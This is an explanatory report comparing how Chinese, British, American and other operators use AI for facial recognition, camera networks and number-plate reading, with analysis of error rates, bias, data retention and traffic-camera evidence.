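# AI surveillance and the tracking of individuals: authoritarian states, liberal democracies and private companies compared

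## What AI tracking is and how its operators can be compared

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to recognise people, follow their movements, link records about them and predict what they will do. Police forces, security services, shops, landlords and advertisers all use it. China runs the largest camera network of any state. British police scan the faces of passers-by from vans, and an American company, Flock Safety, supplies number-plate readers (cameras that record vehicle registrations with the time and place) to police, businesses and homeowners' associations.

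States watched people long before they had software to help. *State of Surveillance*, a 2020 investigation by the online magazine ChinaFile, traces this history in China. In the first decades of Communist rule, a person's work unit provided their job and flat and kept a dossier on them, which neighbours and colleagues helped to fill. Under grid management, a more recent method, a city divides itself into small cells and pays someone to know the people in each. A former mayor of Guangzhou said in 2016 that an administrator with 200 families could roughly remember who they were after one month, had the basic facts on each family after three, and could account for every member after six, by which time the city had paid half a year's salary.

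Cameras, phones and databases made it easy to collect data on people, but reading that data remained about as hard as before. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), from a newsletter whose writers worked as journalists in China, describes police with far more data than they could process. It draws on a 2018 police handbook from Tsinghua University, much of which deals with how to store the data and search it in reasonable time.

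### What AI makes cheaper

An earlier drop in the cost of tracking gave police less reason to be selective about whom they followed. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani compared the costs of different tracking methods, starting from United States v. Jones, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which five justices wrote that 28 days of GPS tracking violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. Following someone covertly on foot takes five FBI agents at about $50 an hour each, or $250 an hour in total, according to TelecomTV's *Mobile networks provide huge cost saving to law enforcement*. Digital Trends reported that physical surveillance from a vehicle cost about $275 an hour, while tracking the person's phone cost as little as four cents an hour. Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to consider such costs when deciding what privacy a person can expect.

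AI similarly reduces the work of reviewing footage and files. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that AI enables mass spying just as computers and networks enabled mass surveillance. He was interested in people's ability to ask questions about video in ordinary language and get answers. Hikvision, China's biggest video surveillance company, already sells this capability. A Hikvision executive told Olcott (2026), in the Financial Times article *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, that police no longer had to review footage by hand. An officer types "a woman wearing a red hat" and the system finds the clips using a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can read, summarise and write it. The previous version could only search if the officer already had a picture.

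Pudong, a district of Shanghai, has a "city brain", a municipal platform that analyses camera and sensor data for city services and policing. In 2021 it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, according to press reports that Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) collected for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in *The party's AI*. If one person could watch ten screens, which is a generous assumption, watching every camera would take 29,000 people at any moment. Covering all 168 hours of the week, with each person working 40 hours and never taking a holiday, would take 4.2 times as many, or about 121,800. Even at twenty screens each, the district would need about 60,900.

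Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, put the price of having a commercial AI model do the same job at roughly ten cents per hour of video. For all of Pudong's cameras, that comes to $696,000 a day, or about $254 million a year. A person watching ten screens would match that price at a wage of one dollar an hour, and at five dollars an hour would cost five times as much as the AI. AI therefore makes it cheaper to watch every camera all the time, but doing so is still expensive for a district.

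Software can analyse camera footage without a person watching it. It can search stored footage when an officer makes a query, or run on a chip inside the camera, as it does in newer Chinese models. It also keeps an index of what it detects, which a human guard does not.

AI cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, a Hikvision salesperson told Olcott, and many authorities are adding AI to old cameras because they cannot afford new ones. Some local governments have delayed payment on existing contracts or not paid at all. In the 12 tenders that the newspaper reviewed, budgets ran from just under 1 million to about 10 million renminbi per district, small sums next to the estimated 300 billion that China spent on the first generation of equipment. Someone also still has to deal with every alert, and an officer can spend an hour on a false one, in which the system has mistaken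 a stranger for a person on its list.

### From the camera to the arrest

Tracking can take five steps. An operator identifies someone by matching a face, a number plate or a phone to a name. It follows them by linking sightings of them in order of time and place. It joins those sightings to other records, such as hotel check-ins or bank accounts, which is called data fusion. It predicts what the person will do. Then it acts, which may mean a fine, a ban from a shop, a police visit or detention.

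Few systems do all five well. A 2019 camera plan for Xiqiao, a tourist town in Guangdong, was designed for following people. ChinaFile found that it would give police at least nine chances to capture a visitor's face on her way up the local mountain, with a tenth camera at the top. Joining data was the weak point at the time. ChinaFile found that no single database held all of China's surveillance data and that officials knew it. In 2020, a newspaper of the Ministry of Public Security described how Hangzhou's system matched a man in the street to a known fugitive and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. That case went from identifying to acting without any prediction.

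A tracking system can be sophisticated at one step and simple at the next. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the data system police in Xinjiang use to flag people for investigation. Advanced computer vision gathers some of its data, but simple rules determine whom the police detain.

Targeted surveillance gathers information about an existing suspect, while mass surveillance gathers information about everyone and then looks for suspects in it. Live facial recognition has elements of both, because it compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of people the operator wants to find. The low cost of analysing data pushes operators towards mass surveillance. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Olcott that China's older network was not good at understanding the intentions of people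 outside explicit surveillance. In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Predictive policing uses data to estimate where crime or unrest will occur or who will be involved, so it requires data on people whom nobody yet suspects.

### Three kinds of operator

In an authoritarian state, which in this report mainly means China, elections cannot remove the rulers, and the courts answer to the same party as the police. In a liberal-democratic state, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, voters can dismiss the government, and judges, legislators and reporters can make the police explain themselves, though they often do so late. A private company watches people to make money or to protect its premises. It can refuse a customer but must go to the state to have anyone jailed.

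Authoritarian states, liberal democracies and private companies all want to monitor people. Albert Fox Cahn, who founded the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told ChinaFile that China differs because it faces no "countervailing price" for doing so openly.

The categories overlap. Baidu, a private technology company, won the contract for the AI platform in one of Pudong's towns, and Chinese firms must supply their own data to police systems with little room to refuse, as NetAskari notes. Foreign companies are in the supply chain too. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS, 2026), an American research group, found references to American and Taiwanese technology in documents on Xinjiang data centres. In the United States, data passes from private owners to government agencies. Businesses and homeowners' associations own what their Flock cameras record, and Sania and colleagues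 describe informal sharing that lets federal agencies get round state laws on number-plate data. Agencies also buy personal data from brokers.

It therefore makes more sense to compare systems than flags. Five questions will do for any two of them:

1. Who can end up on the list?
2. What data does the system use?
3. What happens to a person it flags?
4. Who can see the decision and challenge it?
5. Who can switch the system off?

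On 16 November 2026, Hong Kong police activated facial recognition across SmartView, the city's public camera network. The AI functions cover crowds, number plates and criminal suspects, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The police told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that they would keep personal data for at most six months and that officers would review whatever the system flags before acting (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). They also gave national security as one of the network's purposes. That matters for the first question because the city's authorities have punished nearly 2,000 people for political crimes since 2019 (Tatlow and Feng, 2026, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*). On the fourth question, review by officers of the same force can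 catch mistakes, but it gives the person on the list no way to object.

The systems differ most on the fifth question. Sania and colleagues compared six of them, from Flock's cameras and British facial recognition vans to the IJOP and Sfera, the face-payment system in the Moscow metro. Officials formally dismantled only one, a program for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam, after a series of bias audits. The study mainly concludes that features which help authoritarian practices appear under every type of government, so the type of government alone does not explain the risk. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge because the researchers looked only for features that enable abuse and left the ones that restrain it to future work. That kind of search will find problems in both Amsterdam and Xinjiang. Questions four and five cover the restraints.

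### Where the evidence comes from

Outsiders cannot inspect most Chinese police systems, so researchers study procurement records. ChinaFile collected 76,375 notices from 2004 to 2020 in which government offices invited bids for surveillance equipment or announced who had won. The notices are good evidence of why officials wanted the equipment. In one, a government office in Xiqiao promised a breakthrough in "the difficult problem of how to control people". They are much weaker evidence of results, since a town can plan a system, buy it and never get it to work. ChinaFile could confirm an award in only 22,061 notices, in part because one purchase may generate several notices and because some purchases fell through or left no final announcement.

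The gaps are also not random. Only 176 of the notices came from Xinjiang, even though the build-up there was extensive in those years, and ChinaFile thinks officials probably deleted some after news reports about them. C4ADS later reviewed about 346,000 records from five regions, including 112,077 from Xinjiang, according to Tatlow and Feng, but the two collections cover different years and used different search terms.

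Sales claims are weaker evidence than tenders. At a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026, firms showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation", according to the South China Morning Post (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). Ryan and colleagues warn that officials also have reasons to exaggerate, because they want to look advanced and in step with national policy. Ryan and colleagues still use such claims as a guide to what the state would like to have, which seems fair.

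Leaks and exposed databases give a closer view of daily practice, but they are accidental, and one city's files may not be typical of others. DW reported that the Zhangjiakou police platform a researcher found online was a demonstration version, though it contained real data. Official statistics, including the London police's figures on facial recognition, depend on what an agency chooses to count. Court records have withstood a challenge by the opposing party, but they exist only where someone discovered the surveillance and found a judge willing to hear the case.

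Democracies publish more, so their faults are better documented, and this skews the comparison. Among the six systems in Sania and colleagues' study, only the Amsterdam program has reasonably full public information on its model and training data, and it is also the one whose bias is publicly documented. Secrecy does not follow regime type exactly. Moscow disclosed results from its metro pilot, while Israel's military has revealed little about the oversight of Lavender, its system for identifying militants in Gaza. Still, London's long list of known failures and Urumqi's short one are poor evidence of which city has more failures. For any system, it helps to distinguish what it can do, what its buyers specified it should do, what it has been shown to do, and what the law allows its operator to do.

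### How many cameras China has

The most common figure in this subject, that China has "over 600 million surveillance cameras", is also one of the most weakly supported. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) states it as fact, but Ryan and colleagues point out that there is no official total. The figure probably began as a forecast. In 2017 the market research firm IHS Markit estimated that China had 176 million cameras in 2016 and expected 626 million by 2020, according to TechNode's *China to have 626 million surveillance cameras within 3 years* (2017).

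IHS based its first worldwide estimate on ten years of shipment data and assumptions about how long cameras last in each region and industry, not on a count of cameras, as Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *245 Million Video Surveillance Cameras Installed Globally In 2014* (2015) explains. By December 2019 the firm estimated that 770 million cameras were in place worldwide, about 54 percent of them in China, according to Security Today's *Study* (2019). That share is about 416 million cameras, so China would have had to add another 210 million in about a year to meet the old forecast.

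The reported number of cameras in China has kept growing as it is repeated. Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities* puts it at 700 million and attributes them all to Skynet, the state's video surveillance programme, though it concedes that estimates vary dramatically. In 2017 a People's Daily magazine credited Skynet with 20 million. The figures differ mostly because the IHS estimates cover all professionally installed cameras, including those of private businesses, whereas the magazine was boasting about one government programme. It is defensible to say that China has hundreds of millions of cameras, many of them private, but not that the state has 600 million.

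Hong Kong's figures are more reliable because officials there can count their own equipment. *Sokakta yürüyen herkes takip edilecek* (Makas, 2026) reports 5,000 cameras installed and a target of 60,000 by 2028. But even an accurate count doesn't show what the cameras can do or who receives the images. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 new cameras in 2019, it listed five as suitable for facial recognition, with three meant for the bus station and two for the temple. Pudong's city brain, which had 290,000 cameras, shared a little over 8,000 video channels with the police, according to a 2019 report by a Shanghai news outlet.

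## Recognising faces in public places

Facial recognition software needs a picture in which the face is large and sharp enough to measure. Police use live facial recognition to check passers-by. They also use retrospective facial recognition, usually after a crime, to search a database of known faces for a match to a stored image of an unknown person.

### From a face to an alert

Both methods start with detection. Software looks for faces in each frame of video, cuts them out and straightens them. A neural network then turns each face into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on photographs of many people, adjusting it until two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The individual numbers don't correspond to everyday features such as the width of a nose.

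The police have already made an embedding from each photograph on the watchlist. The system compares the passer-by's embedding with each of these and gives each pair a similarity score. It raises an alert if the highest score reaches a match threshold.

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, uses software from the Japanese company NEC. Its threshold is typically 0.64 and never below 0.6 (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 percent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. The scale is specific to NEC's product, and the same number can mean something quite different in a rival's software.

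An officer near the camera receives the alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person (Garbett, 2026, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology. The Met states in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* that it immediately and permanently deletes the biometric data of passers-by who match nobody on the watchlist. Officers must also delete the watchlist, which they compile at most 24 hours before each deployment.

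### Missed people and false alerts

A police force can count its false alerts because officers stop people and find out who they are, but it cannot count the wanted people its cameras missed because nobody knows they walked past. Testers can measure those misses only by running an experiment with people whose movements they know.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has run such experiments. In 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies along with some police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each. For NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), testers ran the recorded video through software from Corsight, a different supplier from the Met's. They first included the volunteers' photographs in a list with about 180,000 police custody photographs, then removed them, so that any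 alert for a volunteer had to be false.

| Match threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts in 3,988 walks | Expected false alerts with 18,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 people |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 eliminated all 48 false alerts, but the system then missed about 17 in every 100 listed people instead of six. Better software reduces both kinds of error, though the operator still has to choose a threshold.

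The figures in the last column depend on the size of the watchlist, because each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone on it. If two unrelated faces reach the threshold with probability p, the chance of at least one false match on a list of N photographs is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p as long as the result is small. At a threshold of 55, the test implies a p of about one in 100 million. With 180,000 photographs, that produces a false alert for one walk in 570. With 18,000 it would be one in 5,700, and with 1,800 one in 57,000. NPL used this rule to calculate the figures for the two shorter lists from the figure for the long one. The share of listed people the system recognises hardly changes with the length of the list.

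The Metropolitan Police's watchlists have been getting longer. *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the force's log of every deployment, shows 16,843 watchlist entries for Ilford on 6 January and 18,561 for Richmond on 16 October. With a watchlist about 10 percent longer, the same crowd should produce about 10 percent more false alerts.

Garbett suspects that the force keeps adding names to one base list instead of choosing people likely to be in the area. At one deployment in July 2024, the list held nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras captured. The Met told one of her colleagues that it draws each list from a wider pool according to the location and purpose of the deployment. The log fits Garbett's account better. On the day of the Ilford deployment, the force also sent cameras to Harrow, on the other side of London, with a list of 16,834. The two lists could in principle hold different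 people, but separate local choices would be unlikely to produce totals only nine names apart, and lists used on the same day are nearly always this close in size.

### Why streets are harder than mugshots

The best-known accuracy tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By 2023 the French company Idemia had reached 99.88 percent accuracy in NIST's mugshot test with 12 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had placed first in every type of mugshot search, the largest of which again covered 12 million people. On visa and border photographs, its new software made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 submission.

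A mugshot is close to ideal for facial recognition because the person stands still in even light and looks at the camera. People in a street look away, wear hats and block each other from view. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the error rate of live facial recognition has risen by up to 9.3 percent outside test conditions, and lists crowds, poor images and partly covered faces among the causes.

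The setting affected how often the software recognised NPL's volunteers. At a threshold of 55, it recognised 84 percent of them on Oxford Street on 7 July 2022 and 91 percent there a week later. Over all five days the rate ranged from 84 to 93 percent, a slightly wider spread than that between ethnic groups. Some of this variation arose because different volunteers took part on different days. Conditions were good, since every day was bright and sunny and the testers had asked people not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera.

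Facial recognition software used on the street missed about one in ten people on the watchlist, while the most accurate software in NIST's 2023 mugshot test missed about one in 800. The products and tests differed, so the gap can't be attributed to street conditions alone. But a vendor's NIST score is a poor guide to how many wanted people a camera van will detect in a shopping street.

### Counting the Met's mistakes

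From September 2024 to September 2025, the Met carried out 203 deployments and scanned 3,147,436 faces. It got 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, and made 962 arrests. There are two obvious ways to turn the ten mistakes into a rate:

- **Per face:** 10 ÷ 3,147,436 is about 3.2 in a million, or 0.0003 percent.
- **Per alert:** 10 ÷ 2,077 is about 0.5 percent, or one alert in 208.

The error rate per alert is about 1,500 times the error rate per face, and both are correct. The rate per face is the chance that the system will mistake a passing shopper for somebody on the list. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which is the chance that the person in front of them is the wrong one. The force gives only the rate per face in its press release.

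The error rate per alert also depends on how many listed people are in the crowd, which has nothing to do with the quality of the software. In a pilot by the British Transport Police, who police the railways, cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and produced one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Big Brother Watch of a report in the newspaper Metro. That is about three false alerts per million faces, the same rate as the Met's, but an error rate of 100 percent per alert.

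One false alert is too few to establish either rate, but the lack of correct alerts is harder to attribute to chance. At the Met's rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 217 correct alerts. The watchlist might have been much shorter, wanted people might have avoided those stations, or the cameras might have missed them. The force nevertheless moved the trial into Underground stations in August and extended it until November (Police Professional, *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground*, 2026).

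A small trial can mislead in the other direction. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* covers a three-week immigration trial at the port of Holyhead in Wales, which scanned about 7,500 faces. At the Met's error rate, a crowd of that size would produce an average of 0.02 false alerts, so getting none was almost certain and we can't judge the software from it.

Even when an alert is correct, police may only want to check that the person is keeping to the conditions of a court order. Watchlists include registered sex offenders, for example, and at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival the Met stopped 30 of them and found three in breach. These checks help explain why only 46 percent of the alerts in the annual report led to an arrest. Garbett counts 1,130 arrests in the calendar year 2025, and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action.

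False alerts fell from 87.5 percent of the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The 2020 figure comes from only three deployments, but later figures cover millions of faces and have stayed low. The log for 2026 lists 17 confirmed false alerts up to 16 October among roughly 4.6 million faces, or between three and four per million. Each face is checked against a watchlist of about 18,000 people, so this is one false alert in nearly five billion comparisons.

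The log also lists about 50 true alerts as "unconfirmed", and the force counts them as correct. If all of them were mistakes, the rate would rise to about 14 in a million, which is four times the official figure but still low.

At the accuracy the Met has achieved in 2026, a longer watchlist of one million people would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,000, or more than 900 of the same 4.6 million faces instead of 17. Low error rates in London therefore don't carry over to a state that puts a much larger share of its population on a list.

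### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force replied that this came from "a very small sample size" and that the imbalances were not statistically significant. It added that nobody was arrested because of a false alert. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. By contrast, in February 2024 officers held Shaun Thompson, who later took the force to court, for 30 minutes.

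Even ten false alerts can be informative. If the software made mistakes equally often for everyone and half the people it scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten alerts would be for Black people about 5 percent of the time. If 30 percent were Black, the chance would be less than 0.2 percent. At 13.5 percent, the Black share of London's population in the 2021 census, it would be about four in a million. The census figure is too low, because the Met sends its cameras to crime hotspots where the Black population is often above average, but chance is a plausible explanation only if roughly half of the people scanned were Black. Nobody can check what the share was, because the force deletes the faces.

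Unequal error rates can come from the watchlist rather than the software. A false match usually pairs two people who look somewhat alike, so if Black people are over-represented on a watchlist, a Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on it. NPL warns that the make-up of a list can shift error rates between groups. Jake Hurtfurt of Big Brother Watch told the South East Londoner that the list disproportionately targets ethnic minorities.

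NPL's experiment rules out that explanation, because its 180,000 custody photographs were split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. At a threshold of 50, the software still raised false alerts on 1.71 percent of Black volunteers' walks, compared with 0.20 percent of Asian volunteers' walks and none of white volunteers'. At 40, the rate was 10.2 percent for Black women and 0.2 percent for white women. The software was no worse at recognising Black people who were on the list. At a threshold of 55, it recognised 94 percent of Black men, the highest share of any group, and 86 percent of white men, the lowest, though that difference could be due to chance.

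An average false-alert rate can hide this problem. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, suggests that fewer than one person in 1,000 should get a false alert. With a list of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the software is well within that limit for people in general, at one in 1,900, but the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375.

NPL judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55, but only three volunteers got false alerts at that setting, too few to reveal a difference between groups even if there was one. Those three accounted for all seven false alerts. Someone who resembles a person on the list will keep setting off the system, so a tiny average risk can mean repeated stops for a few people who cannot do anything about it.

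*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) had earlier tested the Met's own NEC software on the same volunteers. At thresholds of 0.6 or above, the software had a very low false alert rate, and the differences by race, age and gender were not statistically significant, according to MCTD, a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge. Mansfield told a committee of MPs that a bias against Black people appeared at low thresholds, but that he believed the police did not use those, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The Met ran every deployment in its 2026 log at 0.64.

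The choice of threshold therefore strongly affects how fair a system is, and police have an incentive to set it low. They have already acted on this incentive in retrospective searches. British forces look for suspects among the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, using software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested the software for the Home Office and found that it misidentified Black and Asian people and women far more often than white men. According to POST, Black women had the highest false positive rate, 9.9 percent at a threshold of 0.8. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, revealed that forces successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

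The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* argues that training and established procedures protect the public from this bias, and asks the police inspectorate to examine the matter. The argument has some merit, because a retrospective search gives an operator a list of similar faces to check and does not send an officer to someone in the street. But the operator has to choose among people who look like the suspect, a task in which humans are also prone to mistakes. British police ran 252,798 retrospective searches in 2024, so even uncommon mistakes can add up. POST links one such search to a wrongful arrest.

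### Systems that delete the faces of strangers

For someone whose face matches nobody on a watchlist, what the operator does with the image afterwards matters more than error rates. British police delete it. The Met may list people wanted by the courts, people who have committed serious crimes, and people under court orders or public protection arrangements. Watchlists included an average of 105 under-18s each, and police have listed children as young as 12, according to figures Garbett takes from the newsroom Liberty Investigates. The railway police look for similar groups of adults and also delete unmatched faces automatically, according to Biometric Update's *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations*.

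Police forces have adopted these rules for vans that come and go. Fixed cameras, which the Met has piloted in Croydon, make it harder for passers-by to know when a scan is under way. Hammersmith and Fulham council said in September 2025 that it would add live facial recognition to 20 of its own cameras, whose scans do not appear in the Met's statistics.

Shops can put people on a list with much less evidence. Facewatch, a British company, runs a watchlist service for retailers, whose staff add people they suspect of theft or violence. The person need not have been charged or convicted, and an alert can reach other shops in the area. The company says that it immediately deletes the faces of customers who match nobody and keeps people on the list for up to a year. Its deletion policy resembles the Met's.

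Poor images made a shop watchlist unreliable at the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission described a list of tens of thousands of people, many of them shown in blurry images from security cameras and employees' phones. Over five days, a single image on the list set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time, so many of the alerts must have been false. A match threshold can do little to prevent such errors, because a very poor photograph can resemble many people.

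### Systems that keep them

Hong Kong's SmartView network keeps personal data for up to six months. The police say they want to find suspects and missing people, including lost children and, as The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reported, elderly people with dementia. Each search needs an inspector's approval, according to *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a surveillance newsletter. The police also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls.

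Requiring an inspector's approval restrains a bored or corrupt constable, but it does not limit what the force as a whole can look for. The force can also use six months of footage to search for someone who was not on any list when they walked past. If the city reaches its target of 60,000 cameras by 2028, the same rule will cover twelve times as many cameras as it does now.

Mainland Chinese police use their city networks to look for fugitives and "key personnel", their term for categories of people marked for special monitoring. These include petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities. National rules in force since April 2025 require operators of public security cameras to keep footage for at least 30 days, then delete it once it has served its purpose. Hong Kong's six-month period, by contrast, is a maximum.

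In 2019 the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found a database belonging to SenseNets, a facial recognition company in Shenzhen, China, that anyone could open online. It contained names, identity card numbers and addresses for more than 2.5 million people, along with about 6.7 million location records from the previous 24 hours. Most of the records came from Xinjiang. With so many people in it, the database resembled a register of residents more than a list of suspects, and the system logged people's locations whether or not they matched a wanted person.

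Moscow's cameras cover streets, the entrances of apartment blocks and the metro, where the Sfera system checks passengers' faces against police lists that have included protesters as well as fugitives. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police also stopped people in the metro on public holidays to keep them from demonstrating.

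Moscow also stores the faces of people it is not looking for. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer for the Russian digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, sent her photograph to an anonymous online seller and paid 16,000 roubles, then about $200. She received a list of places where the city's cameras had recorded her over the previous month. The seller could provide it only because the system had kept a record of her, even though she was not wanted for anything.

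Police in New Orleans also received live alerts, from a private network. Project NOLA, a nonprofit organisation founded by a former police officer, ran more than 200 facial recognition cameras on private buildings and kept its own watchlist of wanted people. From early 2023 its system sent alerts to officers' phones, as the Washington Post revealed in May 2025. It stored footage for 30 days, so it could also trace the earlier movements of people newly added to the watchlist. The police chief had paused the alerts to her officers a month before the article appeared, but Project NOLA still owned the cameras and the watchlist.

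US immigration officers can scan someone's face with a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which searches government databases of roughly 200 million images, largely from border crossings and visa applications. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media in 2025, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep each photograph for 15 years, including those of US citizens. NEC supplies the app, according to the government's inventory of AI systems. The Met also buys from NEC but deletes unmatched faces at once, so the difference in how long images are kept comes from the operators' rules rather than the technology.

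Clearview AI, an American company, sells police the ability to search more than 50 billion images, by its own count. It needs no cameras of its own because it copies the images from social media and other websites. People can be in the database even if only a friend or employer has posted their picture. The Met's system checks faces against a watchlist, whereas Clearview's database can include anyone whose picture has been posted online.

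## Number-plate cameras: automatic fines and travel histories

Number plates are designed to be read, which makes them easier for software to identify than faces. A plate reader usually fires an infrared flash, and the plate's reflective coating sends the light straight back, so the characters stand out even at night. Software finds the plate in the image, reads it and adds the time and place. It then checks the registration against a list, such as one of stolen cars or of drivers who have paid a road charge. Mistakes come from misread characters (such as an 8 for a B), copied plates and out-of-date lists. Even a correct match identifies only the car, so someone still has to establish who was driving.

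An enforcement camera keeps a record when a driver breaks a rule, while a tracking network records every passing car for officers to search later. The same equipment can do both. Two plate readers two kilometres apart can enforce a limit of 100 km/h by timing cars between them. A car at the limit takes 72 seconds, and one that takes 60 has averaged 120 km/h. The system must store every plate for about a minute to do this, and if the operator kept the plates for a year, it would have a tracking network.

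### From a photograph to a fine

Cameras enforce speed limits, red lights, bus lanes, congestion charges and low-emission zones. Most of this enforcement needs AI only to read the number plate, because radar, a sensor in the road or a payment record establishes the offence. Detecting phone use is harder, because software has to recognise what drivers are doing with their hands. New South Wales in Australia began using cameras to fine drivers for phone use in March 2020 and for seat-belt offences in July 2024.

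There, the camera photographs the front seats through the windscreen from above. If the software rates an offence as unlikely, the system deletes the image, typically within an hour. Otherwise a trained person examines it. If they confirm the offence, the state's revenue office sends a penalty notice to the car's registered owner, who can pay, name another driver, ask for a review or take the case to court. Using a phone carries five demerit points, and an ordinary driver who collects 13 in three years faces licence suspension.

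Neighbouring Queensland has a similar scheme. The Queensland Audit Office reported in 2025 that its cameras had assessed vehicles about 208 million times in a year, which led to about 114,000 fines, or one for every 1,800 assessments. People could not look at that many photographs, so software selects the ones they review. Reviewers can therefore clear drivers whom the software wrongly flagged, but they can't find offenders it missed.

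Human review doesn't always prevent wrongful fines. In 2023 a Dutch motorist was fined €380 for holding a phone when he had been scratching his head with an empty hand. A human reviewer had approved the photograph. Reviewers who see only pictures that a machine has already marked as suspicious may well come to expect a phone in them.

### Do the cameras prevent crashes?

The evidence is strongest for speed cameras. The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson and colleagues, 2010) found 28 studies that measured crashes, and all of them reported fewer crashes after cameras were installed. Most reported a fall of 14 to 25 percent near the cameras. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and the reviewers rated their quality as moderate at best.

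Regression to the mean can make cameras look more effective than they are. Authorities tend to install them where there have recently been many crashes, and some of those places have had a few unusually bad years, so crashes there would have fallen anyway. In an official 2005 evaluation of British cameras, an analysis of urban sites found that this effect accounted for more of the fall in serious collisions than the cameras did.

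Cheng Keat Tang studied more than 2,500 British camera sites in *Do Speed Cameras Save Lives?* (2017). He estimated that accidents within 500 metres of a camera fell by 17 to 39 percent and deaths by 58 to 68 percent. The benefit faded with distance, and he found signs that accidents rose beyond 1.5 kilometres, perhaps because drivers sped up again. This is a good argument for measuring average speed over a stretch of road, though that requires reading every passing vehicle's plate.

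The case for red-light cameras is weaker. In 2010 voters in Houston, Texas, made the city switch its cameras off. Because the removal did not depend on recent crashes at any one junction, Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher could use it to estimate the cameras' effect. In *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (2020), they found that angle collisions, in which one car hits another from the side, rose by 26 percent without the cameras, while other collisions, such as those caused by sudden braking, fell by 18 percent. They found no evidence that the cameras had reduced accidents or injuries overall.

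For the phone cameras, New South Wales relied on modelling by Monash University, which suggested that the cameras could prevent about 100 fatal and serious crashes over five years. That's plausible, since phones distract drivers, but it is a forecast and isn't comparable with Tang's estimates.

### Errors, revenue and unequal fines

In Baltimore, a speed camera ticketed a stationary car. An audit that the *Baltimore Sun* published in 2014 put the error rate of the city's cameras in 2012 above 10 percent, which would mean about 70,000 wrong tickets. The city had by then suspended the programme. In Queensland, the photographs were not at fault, but a computer error gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points for seat-belt offences that did not warrant them, and some lost their licences.

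Drivers often complain that cameras exist to raise money, and Chicago gave them good reason to. Its camera supplier, Redflex, bribed a city official to win and expand its contract, and the official received a ten-year prison sentence in 2016. But cameras that raise money can also prevent injuries. Stacey Sutton and Nebiyou Tilahun of the University of Illinois Chicago estimated in 2022 that the city's speed cameras had reduced crashes causing injury or death by about 12 percent.

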